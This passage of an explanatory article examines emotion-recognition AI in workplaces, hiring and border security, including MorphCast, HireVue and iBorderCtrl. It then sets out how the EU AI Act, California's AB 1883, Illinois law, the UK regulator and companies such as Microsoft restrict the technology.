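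MorphCast, which works with Zoom, labels people's emotions during meetings. The Decoder's *Pseudoscientific emotion AI is invading the workplace, an Atlantic report shows* reports that the journalist Ellen Cushing tried it for *The Atlantic* in a meeting with her boss. It labelled her mostly "amused", "determined" and "interested", with some moments of impatience. A manager who saw "impatient" beside an employee's name might remember it at the next pay review. Tech Brew notes that employers may not have to tell staff about their use of such tools.

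It is hard to say how common this is. The Irish Times cites an estimate by the consulting firm Gartner that nearly two-thirds of large US companies monitor employees in some form, but that includes logging keystrokes and tracking locations. Employers can also monitor courtesy without a camera. KESQ's *Your boss is watching you* (2026) reports that Burger King's chatbot Patty, which runs in cashiers' headsets, tracks whether they leave out "please" and "thank you". This is still close surveillance, but checking whether someone spoke a word doesn't require a theory of emotion.

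#### What employers hope for and workers fear

Supporters say that emotion tracking could reveal safety risks and disengagement early, according to *AI Emotion Tracking Is Taking Employee Monitoring Into Its Most Personal Territory* (Ascott, 2026), which also reports the danger of inaccurate readings. Jeffrey Stanton, a professor at Syracuse University who studies workplace monitoring, told The Irish Times that expression-tracking cameras could be useful if employers don't use them for "negative feedback". He also expects less resistance where workers help make the decisions. Those conditions would rule out judging individuals meeting by meeting, but might allow an anonymous average for a whole department.

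In a Pew Research Center survey (2023), 70% of Americans opposed employers using face recognition to analyse workers' expressions, and 9% favoured it. A smaller share, 52%, opposed using it to track how often workers take breaks, so respondents were objecting to more than being on camera.

*Emotion AI will not fix workplace* argues that much of the harm people see in the technology is to things its supporters claim it will improve. Trust for London's *Data on our minds* similarly says that employers often introduce tracking to deal with stress and anxiety, but can end up making them worse. Knowing that software monitors them for signs of stress gives workers another reason to be anxious, and a reason to hide those signs from people who might help.

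### Choosing whom to hire

An applicant has even less power than an employee, because refusing an interview usually means losing the chance to get the job. The best-known system for assessing video interviews came from HireVue, a US company whose customers included Hilton and Unilever. Applicants recorded answers to set questions on video. Software analysed their words, voices and facial movements and produced a score that employers could use to decide whom to interview in person.

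HireVue argued that human recruiters are slow, inconsistent and biased, whereas its software applies the same test to everyone. But the same test can still be biased if it gives lower marks to people whose faces move less. The Washington Post's *A face-scanning algorithm increasingly decides whether you deserve the job* quoted Lisa Feldman Barrett, who had just led the 2019 review of faces and emotion, as "strongly skeptical" that the system could understand what it was looking at.

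In January 2021, HireVue announced that it had stopped analysing applicants' faces. It said its language analysis had improved so much that visual data no longer added significantly to its predictions. The company continued to score what applicants said. This is unusually direct evidence that facial analysis added little to language analysis, because HireVue had access to the interviews and a commercial reason to keep a useful feature. However, the software was predicting job performance, so this doesn't show how well it recognised emotions.

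Other companies still offer the service. The Irish Times names Imentiv AI, a Californian start-up that reads emotions from candidates' faces and voices, and Scientific American describes automated assessment as common in South Korea. *Emotion AI will not fix workplace* reports interviews with 14 US job seekers who had experienced such systems. Some feared that a system would expect women to smile more and mark them down if they didn't. They also worried that companies would sell or share the results. Fourteen interviews are too few to establish how often these things happen, but they identify a harm that an accuracy test would miss: an applicant managing her face has less attention for the questions.

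### Judging travellers and suspects

The most serious uses are in security, where a wrong inference can lead to a search, an interrogation or worse. ArtsJournal's *AI Routinely Misreads Emotion In Human Faces. Should We Worry?* quotes an *Atlantic* article reporting that emotion-inference tools are used at airports, in national-security systems and in policing programs said to predict violence.

The European Union spent about €4.5 million on one trial, iBorderCtrl, which ended in 2019. Volunteers at borders in Hungary, Greece and Latvia answered questions from an animated border guard while software scanned their faces for tiny movements that its developers associated with lying. The developers hoped to speed up crossings for honest travellers and let officers concentrate on the rest. In an early test with only 32 people, the system was right about 75% of the time. A reporter for *The Intercept*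 answered all 16 of its questions truthfully, and it classified four of the answers as lies.

Even if the 75% accuracy figure were reliable, it would be far too low for border screening. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 travellers lie about something important. The system would flag 75 of them, along with 24,975 honest travellers, so about 1 in 334 flagged travellers would be lying. Officers would have to question a quarter of all travellers and would still miss 25 liars.

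In 2021, a software engineer told the BBC that he had installed emotion-detection cameras in police stations in Xinjiang, the Chinese region where the authorities have detained large numbers of Uyghurs. He said that police tested the cameras on Uyghurs strapped into restraint chairs, and that the software summarised its results in a pie chart, with a red segment for a negative or anxious state of mind. Anyone restrained by police would have reason to be anxious, whether or not they had done anything wrong.

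## Which uses do laws and companies restrict?

In the European Union, an employer may not use AI to judge from a cashier's face whether she is happy. The law treats counting her smiles differently because it distinguishes detecting an expression from inferring an emotion.

The rules are in the AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence that entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. It bans some practices, sets requirements for systems it calls high-risk, and sometimes requires organisations to tell people about their use of AI. Software that infers emotions can fall under any of the three, depending on where it is used.

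### What counts as emotion recognition?

Article 3(39) of the EU AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system whose purpose is to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, approved in February 2025, explain how the Commission interprets each part of that definition.

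Under the AI Act, biometric data includes faces, voices, gestures, heartbeats and typing rhythm. It does not include the content of written text, so software that looks for anger in emails falls outside the definition. The data doesn't have to identify anyone, whereas the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives biometric data special protection only when someone uses it to identify a person. A camera system that infers emotion from a stranger's face and immediately deletes the image can therefore still be an emotion recognition system.

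Recital 18, one of the explanatory notes at the start of the Act, lists happiness, satisfaction and amusement among its examples of emotions. It doesn't list moods, but the Commission says the list is not exhaustive and "emotion" should be read broadly. The Commission also says a company can't avoid the ban by reporting an "angry attitude" instead of anger. Reporting a "good mood" instead of happiness probably wouldn't avoid it either.

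The recital excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, so cameras that warn sleepy drivers and apps that only assess pain do not count as emotion recognition systems.

It also excludes detecting "readily apparent expressions", such as a frown or a smile, unless the system uses them to identify or infer emotions. For example, the European Commission says that a television broadcaster that tracks how often its newsreaders smile at the camera is not using emotion recognition. It would be using emotion recognition if the system concluded that a newsreader was happy.

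This places the legal boundary between detecting a facial movement and inferring an emotion. The Act has no separate category for perceived-emotion labels, which record what emotion a face appears to show to an observer. The Commission's example of a person "showing" an angry attitude suggests that a developer could not successfully argue that its label "happy" describes only an appearance.

### The ban at work and in education

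Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies to companies that sell such systems and to employers and schools that use them.

The European Commission interprets "workplace" broadly to include shops, cars and online meetings, and to cover trainees, volunteers and job candidates as well as employees. The ban would apply to software that labels people "impatient" during a work call or infers a candidate's emotions from a video interview. A European school could not use a system like the one tried in Hangzhou to sort pupils' faces into "happy", "angry" and "scared", although this article of the law would not stop the system from recording who was reading.

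Recital 44 gives two reasons for the ban. The first is that these systems have limited reliability, specificity and generalisability, which are three of the four criteria in Barrett and colleagues' 2019 review. The second is the imbalance of power between workers and employers, or students and schools. The second reason would remain even if the technology worked perfectly, because a manager who could tell exactly when each employee felt resentful would have more power over them than one with an unreliable camera.

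The exceptions for medical and safety reasons are narrow. The medical exception covers therapy, but not general monitoring of staff for stress or burnout. The safety exception covers protecting life and health, so a shop can't use it to catch staff who steal.

The Commission also accepts that a call centre may use emotion recognition to train an employee if the results don't reach the human resources department and can't affect the person's assessment or promotion. This distinction is sensible, but a court might not accept it, because the article lists only medical and safety reasons. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, as Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* notes.

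### Customers, travellers and suspects

Outside workplaces and education, the Act generally allows emotion recognition but classes it as high-risk. For example, a call centre may track its customers' anger but not its employees'.

The developer of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the quality of its data, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. The system must also be accurate enough for its purpose, and its instructions must state its accuracy. But the Act doesn't specify the ground truth for emotions, so a developer could report 90% agreement with observers' labels without asking anyone on camera how they felt.

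Article 50(3) of the EU AI Act requires anyone who uses an emotion recognition system to inform the people exposed to it, with an exception for some lawful crime detection. The article does not require their consent, so a sign at the entrance may be enough to comply, although data protection law still requires a legal basis for processing their faces. A customer who objects might have to shop elsewhere, and a traveller at a border may have no alternative.

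### Three cameras under the Act

A camera that takes a picture when someone smiles is clearly not an emotion recognition system, because it detects an obvious expression without drawing any conclusion about feelings. For the same reason, Canon's office door, which opened only for smiling employees, would probably not be one either, even if employees disliked it.

A till that counts a cashier's smiles is much like the broadcaster's system. A report that she smiled at 12 of 80 customers, for example, is a count of movements. If the software adds "morale: low", the ban applies, even with the same camera and smile detector, because the software has inferred an emotion.

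It is less clear whether the ban applies when the software only counts smiles and a manager concludes that employees with low counts are unhappy. The ban covers AI systems that infer emotions, and here a human makes the inference. But the Act's definition also depends on a system's purpose, so an employer who bought the counter to find unhappy staff would have a weaker defence than one who bought it to check whether staff greet customers with a smile.

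Annex III of the EU AI Act, which lists high-risk uses, also includes systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. A smile counter used in a cashier's appraisal would probably fall into this category, even if it inferred nothing about her feelings.

Software that reports the cashier's mood is banned unless it serves a medical or safety purpose. The Commission gives nearly the same example, saying that a supermarket may not use cameras to track whether its employees are happy. Software that reports only an anonymous average for the whole shop would probably still be banned if it had to infer each person's emotion first.

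### What changed in 2026?

The EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which was published on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

The amendments to the EU AI Act affected emotion recognition mainly by delaying the obligations for high-risk uses in Annex III. These will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, says the amendments rolled back nothing already in force, so the ban on emotion recognition in workplaces and education remains.

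| Rule on emotion recognition | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban in workplaces and education | 2 February 2025 |
| Fines for breaking the ban | 2 August 2025 |
| Duty to inform people | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk requirements | 2 December 2027 |

For 16 months, a shop that infers its customers' moods has to tell them so, but the system doesn't have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements. The Act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market until their design changes significantly, so some systems may avoid those requirements for longer, and companies have a reason to launch before the deadline.

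The amendments also added two bans, unrelated to emotion recognition, that start on 2 December 2026. According to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, they cover AI systems that generate depictions of child sexual abuse or intimate images of people without their consent.

Orrick reports that the amendments also extend the legal basis for processing some personal data to detect bias. This may help developers check whether a system misreads some groups' faces more often than others. That check requires knowing who belongs to which group, which is often sensitive information.

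Some details are still unsettled. The Commission has published draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems and on the duty to inform people, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

### Has anyone enforced the ban?

BABL AI's *EU Releases Draft Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under AI Act* gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. The 7% figure is higher for companies with revenue above €500 million, so a retailer with revenue of €10 billion could be fined up to €700 million.

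National authorities do most of the enforcement and have only recently started. In September 2026 Denmark's digital agency announced that it had finished its first inspections for banned AI practices, including some in telemarketing (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026)). The Act bans several practices, so these inspections may not have concerned emotion recognition.

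Regulators can also use older laws, such as the GDPR. In 2022 Hungary's data protection authority used it to fine Budapest Bank 250 million forints, then about €670,000, for using AI to analyse customers' emotions in recorded calls. The GDPR also applies to recordings of identifiable faces.

### California's AB 1883

California passed its own workplace ban in 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom approved Assembly Bill 1883, by Assemblymember Isaac Bryan, on 30 September, and it became Chapter 853 of that year's statutes, according to the official text reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026). Some pages still describe the bill as pending.

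The text sets no starting date. *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* explains that California laws generally take effect on 1 January of the following year unless they specify otherwise. Employers therefore have to comply from 1 January 2027.

The law forbids public and private employers to use AI surveillance tools to recognise, infer or predict an employee's emotional state. It also bans using these tools to collect neural data, meaning measurements of nervous system activity.

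The text of California's ban is broader than ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) suggests in describing it as covering predictions from biometric data. A surveillance tool can be any system that collects employees' data, communications or behaviour by means other than direct human observation. California's ban would therefore cover software that scans staff messages for signs of frustration, whereas the EU's ban covers only inferences from biometric data.

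In other respects the California law is narrower. It protects employees, so it doesn't appear to cover job applicants, and it doesn't cover customers or students. The same systems can therefore have a different status in each place:

| System | EU | California, under AB 1883 |
|---|---|---|
| Camera that waits for a smile | not emotion recognition | allowed |
| Till that counts a cashier's smiles | not emotion recognition, but probably high-risk if used to appraise her | allowed if it infers no emotional state |
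| Software that reports the cashier's mood | banned, with medical and safety exceptions | banned, with safety and federal exceptions |
| Software that reports a customer's mood | high-risk, and customers must be told | not covered |
| Software that infers a job applicant's emotions from video | banned, with the same exceptions | apparently not covered |

#### Exceptions and penalties

AB 1883 does not prohibit employers from using a surveillance tool "to ensure safety", but it doesn't define safety. In an earlier version, described in an April analysis by the California Assembly, this exception did not cover AI that inferred workers' emotions, but the final text has no such limit. An employer could now argue that it needs to detect anger to prevent violence, and the courts may have to decide when that argument is valid.

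Another exception covers developing aircraft and developing products or services for national security, military, space or defence purposes. It applies only where the employer reasonably needs the tool to comply with a federal law, regulation or binding contract.

The penalty is up to $500 for each violation. How much that deters an employer depends on what counts as one violation, which the law doesn't define. Suppose a company monitors 1,000 employees for 250 working days. The maximum penalty is $500,000 if each employee counts as one violation, but $125 million if each employee counts as a new violation every day. Courts can also order an employer to stop, and the state can seek punitive damages and legal costs.

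The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the law. California Farm Bureau's *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026) says that employees can also sue, but California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* says that legislators had removed that right in the Senate. It may still be unsettled whether employees can sue, because one clause still mentions an employee recovering a penalty. A separate California law, the Private Attorneys General Act, also lets workers sue over many breaches of the Labor Code.

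Amendments in the legislature removed much else from the bill. Earlier versions, summarised in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026), would also have restricted facial recognition and inferences from the way people walk. With some exceptions, they would have banned employers from using surveillance tools to infer a worker's religion or disability.

### Consent laws in Illinois

Illinois regulates some of the same technology. Since 2020, employers there who use AI to analyse video interviews have had to tell applicants beforehand, explain how the system works and get their consent. The law covers job applicants, whom California's new law seems to leave out, though few of them are in a position to refuse.

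Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires companies to get written consent before they collect scans of face geometry. Individuals can sue companies that violate it for $1,000 or more. The law doesn't mention emotions, but it can apply to emotion software that scans face geometry.

### Britain's warning

In October 2022 the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, warned organisations about software intended to read emotions from faces, voices or movements. Its deputy commissioner, Stephen Bonner, said that such technologies might not work yet, "or indeed ever". The regulator was particularly worried about discrimination, and said it had not yet seen emotion AI that complied with data protection law.

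The warning did not ban anything. Under British data protection law, an organisation has to show that its use of people's data is fair, necessary and proportionate. The law can therefore stop harmful uses that a list of banned practices would miss, such as the unfair use of a smile counter on staff. But it has no plain rule on whether a shop's camera is legal, and the regulator has to argue each case on its facts.

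### What Microsoft withdrew

In June 2022 Microsoft announced that its Face service would stop estimating people's emotional states. It also withdrew general access to several other attributes, including gender, age and smile. The change applied to new customers immediately, and existing customers had until 30 June 2023 to stop using the attributes. Microsoft's reasons included privacy, the lack of scientific agreement on what emotions are, and doubts about whether inferences from faces hold across regions and groups of people.

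Microsoft's removal of smile detection went further than the EU's later law, because detecting a smile requires no theory of emotion. Microsoft was concerned that open access to such attributes could expose people to stereotyping, discrimination or unfair denial of services. A company that sells software to thousands of customers can't easily check whether each of them uses a smile score to take photographs or to judge staff.

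Microsoft has since treated emotion and smile detection differently. Its later documentation lists emotion and gender as retired but smile as "limited", meaning customers can ask for access if they have a responsible use for it. The company also kept some of these abilities for accessibility tools such as Seeing AI, an app that describes the world to blind people. Such tools could give blind users information that sighted people can see for themselves, such as whether a friend is smiling.

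Amazon kept emotion labels in its Rekognition service after Microsoft's announcement. It tells customers in its documentation that the labels describe the physical appearance of a face and should not be used to determine what a person feels. This description is accurate, but customers can easily ignore the warning because labels such as "happy" are words for feelings.

Companies can reverse these policies, which affect only their own customers. After Microsoft withdrew its emotion labels, a developer could still switch to Amazon's or train a model on AffectNet.

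### Are the rules too narrow or too broad?

The EU's ban seems too narrow if its purpose is to protect people with little power. A suspect in a police station or a migrant at a border has at least as much to fear from a wrong inference as an office worker does, but the Act regulates most such uses instead of banning them. Defenders can point to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems and to possible benefits for public safety. Their case is weaker if the systems don't work, and the EU's own iBorderCtrl trial gave little reason to think that they do.

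Both bans also apply only to systems that infer emotion, but some of the harm to workers doesn't depend on inference. Having to grin at a terminal every morning is just as tiring for a cashier whether the software calls the result "happiness" or "smile score". A company can remove the word "happy" from its dashboard and keep the cameras, the targets and the rankings. Neither ban stops an employer from demanding smiles, though the high-risk rules may restrain systems that score them in the EU from December 2027.

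The argument that the rules are too broad is stronger for tools that workers choose for themselves. A worker might want a private warning that they look exhausted and miserable, or help understanding colleagues' expressions. The European Commission recognises that emotion recognition can be useful in medical care and accepts that the medical exception can cover assistance for autistic or blind employees. A private well-being app for people without a medical need is harder to fit under that exception. Lawmakers could exempt tools that don't show their results to the employer, although an employer might still press staff to share them.

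Business groups objected to AB 1883 for a different reason. The California Farm Bureau said it would severely restrain tools for safety, productivity monitoring and worksite access control. That criticism fits the earlier drafts better than the final law, which bans only emotional inference and collecting neural data. Employers can still time workers' tasks, track their location and film them all day.
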